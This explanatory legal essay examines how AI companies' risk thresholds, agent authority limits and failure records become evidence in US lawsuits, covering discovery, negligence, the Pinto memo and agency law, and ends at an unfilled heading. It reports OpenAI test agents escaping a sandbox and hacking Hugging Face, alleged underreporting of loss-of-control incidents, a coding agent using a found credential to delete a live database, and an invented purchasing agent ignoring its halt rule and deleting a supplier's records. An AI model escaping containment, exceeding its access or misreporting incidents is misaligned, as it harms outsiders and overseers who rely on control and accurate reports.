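# Legal exposure from disclosing AI risk thresholds and failures

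## What AI companies write down about risk, and how it reaches a court

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish policies on how capable a model may become before they add safeguards. They set written limits on what an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, may do without a person's approval. They also keep reports and logs of what has gone wrong. Under US law, someone who sues such a company over an injury can usually obtain these documents, published or not, and may be able to show them to a jury. Legal exposure from disclosure is the added risk of losing a lawsuit, or of paying more in one, because the company wrote this information down or made it public.

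A common worry is that this legal exposure leads companies to write less, or more vaguely, and that this harms safety. The worry arises mainly in the United States, where much of the litigation is taking place and courts give each side unusually wide access to the other's files, far wider than most European courts do.

### Three kinds of record

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, or of dangerous capability, at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. Older hazardous industries often write theirs as numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation standard that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They found no AI company with a comparably clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Companies had instead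 written capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate, and Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The difference may matter little to a court, since the company set either kind of threshold for itself, and the term "risk threshold" covers both.

These thresholds are mostly public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. These frameworks are policies on how the companies assess and limit severe risks. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework at the time, for example, rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk once it could give a novice meaningful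 help in creating a known threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds.

An authority limit is a written limit on what an AI agent may do without a human's approval. A hospital that uses an agent to manage appointments might let it move single bookings freely, require a clerk's approval before it cancels more than ten at once, and bar it from clinical notes. These limits usually appear in a system's settings, an internal policy or the contract between developer and customer, and outsiders seldom see them. The business that deploys the agent may add its own limits to the developer's, so a single accident can involve two sets.

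A failure record is any document of a safety failure, such as an incident report, a failed test, a log or a later review. Companies publish only some of these records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger figure counts losses of control during testing, not successful attacks. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had publicly reported at most about a third of the incidents.

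Agents also generate records of their failures without anyone deciding to write them, because agents act by sending commands to other software, and computer systems routinely log the commands they receive. Investigators at Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the intruding agent took between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI could not have prevented that account just by writing less down itself. Two timestamps in a log can also establish how long a company took to respond. California alleges that in a later episode, on 20 September, OpenAI detected an escaping agent within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

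### From complaint to trial

Litigation over a school shooting in Canada shows the early stages of a US civil suit. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and had not told the police. Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district brought 41 suits, now before a federal court in California, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

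A risk threshold is close to the centre of the dispute. OpenAI says the account did not meet its standard for alerting the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) gives that standard as an imminent and credible risk. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Any document recording that recommendation would be an important failure record.

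A suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. To decide that motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. OpenAI filed its motion on 18 November 2026, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police, that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, and that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside the law on defective products. The court can rule on all three points without finding out what the two employees recommended.

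To survive a motion to dismiss in federal court, a complaint must contain enough factual detail to make the claim plausible, under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The lawyer Gregory Garre, in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised *Twombly* as requiring more than "labels and conclusions". Under *Iqbal*, as quoted in a client alert by Sher, Logue and Arzón (2009), the federal pleading rule "does not unlock the doors of discovery" for a plaintiff who has only conclusions. Plaintiffs therefore need facts before they can demand the defendant's files. State courts, where California and some private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, apply their own rules, though the order of events is broadly similar.

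During discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, sets the scope of discovery in federal court. A party may obtain any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A party may withhold privileged communications, such as confidential legal advice, but must expressly claim the privilege and describe each item it withholds. Proportionality depends on factors such as the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the cost of producing the material, and which side has better access to the information. The last factor tends to favour someone suing an AI company, because the company holds nearly all the information.

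A company worried about trade secrets can ask for a protective order. If the company shows good cause, the judge may restrict who sees a document and how they may use it, or forbid its disclosure entirely. Usually the plaintiff's lawyers and experts can read the material but the public cannot.

After discovery, a judge may decide the case on the undisputed facts, the parties may settle, or the case may go to trial. Most civil suits never reach a jury. But if the parties settle after discovery, both sides have already read the documents, so a damaging memo can increase the settlement amount even if no juror sees it.

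### Written, published, discoverable, admissible

Discussions of legal exposure often fail to distinguish between a record being written, published, discoverable, and admissible. Suppose an engineer writes an internal report that a model failed a safety test. The report is published only if the company releases it, by choice or because a statute requires it. It is discoverable if an opponent in a lawsuit can demand a copy, and admissible if the judge will allow the jury to consider it.

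Whether the company published the report has almost no bearing on whether it is discoverable. Rule 26 has no exception for documents a company meant to keep private, and it expressly provides that a record need not be admissible to be discoverable. The test is now relevance to a claim or defence. Until 2015 the rule also contained the phrase "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. EDRM's *Did the 2015 Deletion of “Not Reasonably Calculated” From Rule 26(b)(1)* (2025) recounts that many courts and lawyers kept using the phrase after its deletion. Relevance in discovery is typically broader than the standard for evidence at trial, according to Scobie and Edwards's practice guide in *Litigation 2026* (2026).

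Admissibility is a narrower question, decided later. Parties in a federal case normally list the documents they may offer at least 30 days before trial, and each side then has 14 days to object. A judge can exclude a document if it is irrelevant, or if the risk that it will unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The hearsay rule excludes many statements made outside court, but it does little to keep out a company's own documents, because an opponent can generally use a party's own statements against it.

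A confidential record can also become public through a lawsuit. Protective orders govern what the parties exchange, but once a party puts material into a court filing, the public has a strong claim to see it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. She found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's access to court records, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, including for passages of operational guidance on making weapons, and ordered the plaintiffs' complaints to be made public by 8 December, otherwise unredacted. The suits were still at the preliminary motions stage.

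A company may still have to produce an unpublished document in discovery if a suit survives dismissal. Publication matters mainly earlier, when the plaintiff needs enough facts to draft a complaint. On 29 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over it. LASST could describe what happened without discovery because OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had issued reports describing a swarm of about 700 agents. LASST's complaint gives roughly the same number, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST also argues that OpenAI knew beforehand that its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI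 Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Internal records would matter much more than public ones on that point.

Government plaintiffs depend less on what companies publish, because they can investigate before they sue. For example, California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from what OpenAI had told investigators.

A published threshold, unlike an internal document, is also a statement to customers, investors and the public. If the company does not do what it announced, that statement may be false or misleading, which can support a separate legal claim even if the company's conduct was otherwise lawful.

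### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case shows how far discovery can extend. The *New York Times*, other news organisations and authors are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their work without permission. The plaintiffs wanted to examine what ChatGPT produces for its users, and OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversation logs. In July 2025 the news organisations asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and they accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

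Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that plan on 7 November and required the entire sample (*Order*, 2025). She cited an earlier case in which a California court had ordered the AI developer Anthropic to produce a full sample of 5 million records to music publishers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court reasoned that logs containing none of the plaintiffs' text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, and that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order protected users' privacy enough. It also found that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

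In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs and portions of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

These rulings are about copyright, and the logs are customers' conversations, not safety assessments, so a judge in an injury case would weigh relevance and burden afresh. Still, the comparison does not favour a company hoping to withhold safety records. A plaintiff harmed by a model would ask for tests of the behaviour that caused the harm. That request is much smaller and more obviously relevant than one for 20 million chats, many of which have nothing to do with the plaintiffs.

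Deleting records gives a company only limited protection. Once it reasonably anticipates litigation, it must preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for failing to do so. According to an October 2026 article in the National Law Review, the court in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete. In the same litigation, however, the court declined to impose sanctions over lost chat logs that were not relevant. The article also notes that a litigant can subpoena records from third parties, so a company may achieve little by deleting its own copy.

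### The argument in five premises

In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column published on 2 October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They argue that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect the companies' general counsels to push for less candour, and they call this the rational legal move. They also give the opposing view, that lawyers for the AI companies will cite the same warnings as proof that their clients spoke openly about dangers and took pains to protect users. The column is a forecast by two journalists and names no company that has toned down its documents on legal advice, but it fairly represents what many people believe.

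Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Records of risk thresholds, authority limits and failures reach court.
2. Once there, they raise a company's liability more than they lower it.
3. Vague or missing records would lower that liability.
4. Companies act on this by writing less, or less plainly.
5. The resulting vagueness makes AI less safe.

The rules of discovery largely establish the first premise, at least for a suit that survives dismissal. They also weaken one conclusion people draw from it. If an opponent can obtain unpublished records, a company that publishes less makes a complaint harder to draft and avoids some claims about false statements, but its files are as dangerous as before. To change what a jury might read, the company would have to stop writing things down or write so vaguely that its documents prove nothing, and automatic logs would remain in either case.

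The second premise depends on legal doctrine. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a written threshold may show either that a company knew of a danger or that it took the danger seriously and acted. The third premise does not follow from the second and needs its own support. A company with no record of a safety test has nothing damaging to hand over, but it also cannot show that it tested, and its opponent can invite the jury to conclude that it never looked for problems.

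The fourth premise is about how companies behave, so it could be false even if the legal analysis behind it is correct. Companies also write for regulators, customers, insurers and their own engineers, all of whom may want precision. The fifth premise depends on which documents become vague. A loosely worded public policy may do little harm if engineers still work from exact internal limits. If the internal limits also become vague, the people operating the system may no longer know when to stop it.

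If all five premises hold, an obvious remedy would be to shield candid records from use in court, or to reduce the liability that makes them dangerous. Either step would ease some of the external pressure on AI companies, meaning the consequences they face from outsiders for unsafe conduct. It would also leave more to self-governance, the safety rules that a company sets, applies and can change by itself. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for their own revision, and Koessler and colleagues thought regulators, not companies, were the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Whether the remedy would be worthwhile therefore depends on whether voluntary self-governance reduces harm when no outsider is pressing companies to do so.

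## How a written risk threshold changes a negligence claim

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence even if the two have no contract. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), US tort law, the law of civil wrongs, places everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A plaintiff must prove four elements: the defendant owed them a duty, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Tort law varies by state, but these elements are much the same in all of them. A written threshold or risk estimate affects breach most, though it can also affect the other elements.

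### Duty and foreseeability

A developer owes a duty of care to people whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. If a company's safety framework contains a threshold for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and someone later uses its model to make one, the company can hardly argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Foreseeability is especially important when a third party misuses a model, because courts now tend to hold that the misuse ends the developer's liability only if the developer could not have foreseen it.

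But foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated, so a company that wrote nothing down may be no better off. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings from experts, as well as from the companies themselves, to support a finding that misuse was foreseeable. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI model creates a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the test environment. They published it two years before OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox. A plaintiff could cite the article even if OpenAI had never recorded the same concern.

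A court may find no duty of care even when harm was foreseeable. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought it would be bad for society to impose it.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A company breaches its duty if it takes less than reasonable care. The best-known way to make this precise comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

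B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so in practice P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, because judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and because nobody has reliable figures. A company that has written a risk estimate is unusual because it has supplied the figures itself.

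Suppose an AI company's engineers write in a memo that a model has a 3% chance of causing outsiders a $2 billion loss during the one year it will run. A $30 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss from $60 million to $20 million. Because the safeguard costs less than the $40 million it saves, reasonable care requires it. If the company goes without it and the loss occurs, the plaintiffs can argue breach almost entirely from the company's own numbers.

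If the safeguard instead cost $60 million and all the other figures stayed the same, it would cost more than the $40 million expected loss it would avoid, so under the formula it was reasonable for the company to go without it. The memo would then help the defence, because it is evidence that before anyone was hurt, the company had identified the danger, priced a remedy and rejected it for a defensible reason. Without the memo, the company would have to reconstruct that reasoning for trial, and the plaintiffs could dismiss it as an afterthought.

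This defence depends on the accuracy of the estimates. The plaintiffs' experts would challenge the $2 billion figure, because even the $60 million safeguard would be worth buying if the possible loss were more than $3 billion. They would also check whose losses the engineers had counted, since the formula covers harm to everyone.

Whether a precaution passes a cost-benefit test can depend on the value assigned to each death. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, valued each death in a vehicle fire at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all such deaths would be worth $2.20 per new car. Burn victims who later sued GM argued that it could have moved the fuel tank to a safe position for $8.59 per car, which is more than the benefit Ivey calculated. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, repeated the calculation with $7 million per death, a typical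 estimate in the economic literature around the time of the 1999 trial, and got a benefit of $77 per car, well above the cost of moving the tank.

### Causation and damage

The plaintiff must also show that the harm probably would not have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. This can be difficult with AI. A person whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used a model, let alone which one.

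An internal estimate can help fill the gap. In the example, the safeguard would cut the risk from 3% to 1%, preventing about two in three losses, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one. If the engineers had expected a cut only to 2%, the safeguard would have prevented one loss in three, and the memo would favour the defence on causation even if the safeguard was cheap enough that omitting it was careless. A court would normally also want evidence about the actual accident, such as logs from which an expert could judge whether the safeguard would have worked.

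A written threshold has little bearing on the damage element of a negligence claim. A company that crosses its own threshold and injures nobody is not liable in negligence. If it injures someone, compensation depends on the actual injury, not on the loss the company predicted. Some of the harms that safety frameworks address may not count as damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues give election interference as an example, because it does not translate easily into physical injury or property damage.

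### When a company's own rule counts as the standard of care

A capability threshold is a rule that the company set for itself, and it supplies no costs or probabilities for the Hand formula. If the company breaks the rule, US courts usually let the jury consider the breach as evidence of negligence, but not conclusive evidence.

The Indiana Supreme Court explained why in a case brought by Ruth Ann Wright, who slipped on water in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart's store manual required employees to clean up spills immediately, although witnesses disagreed about whether it applied outdoors. The trial judge told the jurors that violations of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The jurors assessed Wright's damages at $600,000, reduced to $420,000 because they found her 30% at fault.

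In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Boehm reasoned that a company may set rules stricter than ordinary care, or for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping a shop attractive. He added that ordinary care is an objective standard, so a company's own view of how careful it should be, however sincere, does not determine its liability, whether that view is laxer or stricter than the law. Boehm wanted a rule that "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm". Otherwise the most cautious companies would face the strictest legal standard.

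Other courts have treated internal rules slightly differently. Boehm cites a New York decision that bars jurors from treating the breach of an internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A Florida court admitted such rules as evidence with an express caution that they are not the legal standard. In a later case against a school, summarised by Indiana Courts (2010), the judges applied the *Wright* principle to an instruction that could have let jurors find negligence merely because the school had not set up a first-aid team.

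The same reasoning should protect an AI company that sets an unusually strict threshold or strict written limits on its agents. This protection is incomplete because the jury can still see the rule. During jury selection in *Wright*, the plaintiff's lawyer asked a potential juror how she would feel if she broke the rules in her own employer's handbook. She agreed that she would have fallen below what the company considered reasonable. Some jurors will probably think this way whatever the judge tells them.

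An internal rule also carries more weight if it matches industry practice. Courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Most of the frameworks in METR's survey contain capability thresholds, so a plaintiff could argue that a developer without one has departed from normal practice. Matching competitors may not protect a developer either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A developer therefore cannot avoid a demanding standard of care simply by having no written standard of its own.

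### Knowledge and punitive damages

Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation for the victim, to punish the defendant. They generally depend on what the defendant actually knew. In California, a plaintiff can obtain them by proving that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. The evidence must be clear and convincing and, if the defendant is a corporation, must implicate an officer, director or managing agent.

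Internal documents are often the best evidence of what those people knew. In the $30 million version of the example, a memo signed by a senior executive would establish that the company's leaders knew of a 3% chance of a $2 billion loss and of a worthwhile safeguard, and chose not to buy it. If nobody had made the estimate, the company might still be negligent, but conscious disregard would be much harder to prove. The worry about written records is most justified here, and a further concern is that companies may prefer not to investigate.

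Punitive damages are uncommon, however. The legal scholar David Luban estimated that juries awarded them in only about 3% of the cases plaintiffs won, with a median of around $50,000, according to Multinational Monitor (1999). In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. Companies worry about the rare enormous award, the most famous of which involved the Ford Pinto.

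### The Ford Pinto memo

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with permanent disfigurement. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a state appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

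In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the appeal court found ample evidence of conscious disregard. Ford's crash tests had punctured the Pinto's fuel tank at 21 miles per hour, and changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The test results reached the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that senior management knew about the danger and the inexpensive fixes and went ahead to save money. The jury also had an internal financial review, which managers had discussed in April 1971, of how much Ford would save by postponing fuel-system improvements.

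The famous Pinto memo is a different document from that financial review. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, traces the memo's history. Ford prepared it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, which was considering a new rule. Ford's analysts compared a cost of $137.5 million, or $11 per vehicle, with benefits of $49.6 million, and valued each death at $200,000. They were studying fires after rollovers, whereas Gray's car had been hit from behind. The figures also covered American cars in general, according to a summary of Schwartz's findings on Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation.

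Schwartz writes that the judge excluded this memo and the jury never saw it, but Viscusi writes that it was used in court to portray Ford as callous. Tamura's opinion fits Schwartz's version better, because neither of the two internal reports he describes in his account of the facts is this memo.

Schwartz thought it plausible that Ford had rejected about $9 worth of structural improvements per car because of their cost, knowing that more people might die as a result. He also warned against treating the appeal court's account of the facts as neutral, because the court had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Ford had argued at trial that the other car was travelling at over 50 miles per hour, and the plaintiffs accepted that a state-of-the-art fuel system could fail at that speed.

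The case therefore suggests that candid internal documents can support punitive damages, but it is poor evidence that a company will be punished for sending a regulator a cost-benefit analysis. Plaintiffs can use such documents in more than one case. In a Georgia case over a fatal fire in a Ford Mustang II, the court quoted an internal recommendation to postpone fuel-system improvements and save $20.9 million, and the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. Ivey's GM memo featured in the 1999 trial, where a Los Angeles jury awarded six burn victims $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1.1 billion.

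### Viscusi's mock jurors

In all these cases the company had also sold a car that burned, so it is hard to tell how much the documents added. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tried to isolate their effect in an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service. He argued in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) that liability should depend on a company's safety decision, not on whether it had analysed the risk first.

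Participants read about a carmaker that had decided against changing an electrical system, although the change would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. Courts had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. After reading standard legal instructions, participants said whether they would award punitive damages and how much. Viscusi ran a follow-up with 206 more people. The table gives the results for the scenarios in which the change cost $4 million per life saved.

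| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA did | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer did an analysis, but the company did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

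Under the Hand formula, none of these companies was negligent if a life is worth $3 million, because the change cost $4 million per life saved. Most participants still wanted to punish them. The analysis mainly affected the size of the awards, which were larger against companies that valued lives more highly. Viscusi suggests this may be because participants took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

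He also blames hindsight. Jurors weigh a few hundred dollars against a person's death, whereas the company had to weigh costs and probabilities across a whole fleet. Judge Frank Easterbrook made the same point in a case about an escalator's emergency stop button: "the passenger injured by a stop presents himself as a person, not a probability."

The experiment supports the belief that a written risk analysis can increase what a company pays. It gives less support to the belief that having no analysis is safe, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the company without one. Participants had learned, however, that this company suspected some risk but thought it insignificant. They also knew that courts had already awarded compensation, so the results do not show whether an analysis makes a company more likely to lose a case.

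Real trials also differ from a questionnaire because jurors deliberate together and judges can reduce their awards. The $10 million median award is 12.5 times the compensation, a ratio that would now be vulnerable on appeal. Viscusi reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges who answered similar questions made fewer mistakes about risk than the mock jurors.

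Other scholars disputed what to make of the findings. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result was unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Vidmar, of Duke Law School, criticised the claims about tort reform in a 2002 book on punitive damages that included Viscusi's study. Exxon had funded part of the mock-jury research behind that book while it was contesting a huge punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Because of that funding, the Supreme Court declined to rely on the research when it decided the case in 2008.

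### Whether documented care protects a company

Kierans and colleagues disagree with the companies' worried lawyers, arguing that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability because the developer can use it to prove that it took care. They draw much of their support from other hazardous industries. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that documenting good governance can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. In aviation, software developers must document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it, and Kierans and colleagues think this has helped the industry innovate by making liability more predictable.

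Neither comparison settles the question for AI. The nuclear research draws on professionals' judgements and does not compare court outcomes for companies with good and poor documentation. Federal law also caps American nuclear operators' liability for accidents. In aviation, documentation is compulsory and outsiders check it, so a manufacturer's records carry more authority than a policy that an AI company wrote and assessed itself.

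A Texas case over a Ford seat belt shows how much an outside check can matter. The jury awarded punitive damages after the plaintiffs' expert testified that Ford weighed the cost of repairing a defect against the cost of deaths, injuries and lawsuits. An appeal court overturned the award because the part was consistent with designs that the regulator, NHTSA, had found acceptable in its own analysis.

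Still, Kierans and colleagues are probably right about companies that find a danger, act on it and record both steps. Viscusi's experiment did not test such a company, since every carmaker in it had rejected the safety improvement. His court cases are also a skewed sample, because when an analysis leads a company to fix a defect, there may be no accident and so no trial to study. Records are most dangerous to a company that knew about a serious risk and did little, which is the conduct that negligence law is supposed to discourage. Companies that reasonably rejected an expensive safeguard are in between, because a jury may find them liable even though the law should protect them.

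### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so a memo showing that it took care is no defence. In the Pinto trial, Grimshaw's case went to the jury on negligence and strict liability, while Gray's family relied on strict liability alone and won $559,680.

One form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts consider how serious the risk is and whether reasonable care can reduce it. A developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk could therefore help a plaintiff argue that training or releasing advanced models is abnormally dangerous. However, Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category.

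A product liability claim is the more likely route. Product liability law combines strict liability with tests that resemble negligence, in a mix that varies by state. In 2024 most courts that had considered the question did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object, but that may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, and OpenAI is now contesting the same issue in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Under the directive, injured people do not have to prove negligence. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court will presume the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

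Strict liability would change who bears the loss in the earlier example. Under the Hand formula, the company could reasonably decline to buy the $60 million safeguard, and the victims of an accident would bear the $2 billion loss. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them. It would still have no financial reason to buy the safeguard, which would cut its expected damages by only $40 million. But it would have less reason to avoid writing the memo, because it would owe compensation with or without one. It would still risk punitive damages, for which its knowledge would matter as much as before.

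## Written limits on what an AI agent may do alone

A risk threshold usually covers a whole model, while an authority limit applies to an AI agent's individual actions. Many of these actions, such as ordering goods, moving money or changing another company's data, affect outsiders directly. Contract law therefore matters as well as tort law, and a written limit can help a company under one and hurt it under the other.

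Take an invented furniture maker that uses an AI agent to buy materials through its suppliers' websites. Its written policy contains four types of limit:

| Type of limit | The furniture maker's rule |
|---|---|
| Spending cap | The agent may spend up to $10,000 per order |
| Permitted systems | The agent may use suppliers' order forms but may not change their records |
| Actions that need approval | The purchasing manager must approve larger orders and new suppliers |
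| Conditions for halting | The agent must stop if an order fails twice |

One night an order for oak fails twice because of a fault on a supplier's website. The agent continues anyway, orders $250,000 of oak, and then deletes the supplier's stock records while removing a duplicate entry. The supplier wants payment for the oak, plus the $60,000 it spends rebuilding the records.

### Access controls and terms of use

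An authority limit sets what an agent may do, but the agent can exceed it unless an access control prevents that. The furniture maker's $10,000 cap works as an access control if the company's software rejects every order above that amount. If the cap appears only in a policy document or in the agent's instructions, a larger order can still go through.

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a case at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was assigned to work only in a test environment, but its access wasn't limited to that environment. It found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

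Terms of use are a contract between the developer and its customer. They may forbid certain uses or cap what the developer owes if something goes wrong. The oak supplier never agreed to them, so they generally cannot take away its claims.

### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or company, called the principal. For example, an employee might sign contracts for an employer. An agent with actual or apparent authority can commit the principal to a contract.

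Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, judged by what the agent could reasonably understand from the principal's words and conduct. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has the power to act.

A company that appoints a purchasing manager, for example, leads suppliers to think that she can place the orders such managers normally place. If the company has privately told her to spend no more than $10,000, she has no actual authority to spend more. A supplier may still be able to enforce a larger order, because the company created the impression that she could place it. The claim would fail if the supplier knew about the cap, because it could not then have reasonably believed that she had authority to exceed it.

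Suppose a court applied the same rules to the AI agent. The furniture maker had registered the agent as an authorised buyer on the supplier's website and had paid for all its earlier orders. If the company never mentioned the cap, the supplier has a good argument for apparent authority. The company could reply that those orders were all around $8,000, so a reasonable supplier would have checked before accepting one for $250,000. The secret cap doesn't strengthen that reply, which relies on the order history.

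If the company had written on its account form that orders above $10,000 needed the purchasing manager's approval, the supplier's claim for the oak would probably fail. The claim might still succeed if the company had often paid for such orders without approval, or if it kept the oak after discovering the mistake.

The company usually stands to lose less than the full price of the order. If the company is bound but refuses the oak, and the supplier resells it for $220,000, the supplier can normally recover the $30,000 difference and the costs of reselling.

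Disclosure can therefore reduce a company's exposure in contract, provided the people who deal with the agent are told of the limit. A line on the order form may be enough, but a page on the company's website that the supplier had no reason to read may offer little protection. The wording also has to be specific, because a supplier could not tell from a promise that "our AI agents operate under appropriate human oversight" that a $250,000 order was unauthorised. If lawyers recommend vague language to protect a company in tort, the company could lose a defence in contract.

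### Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

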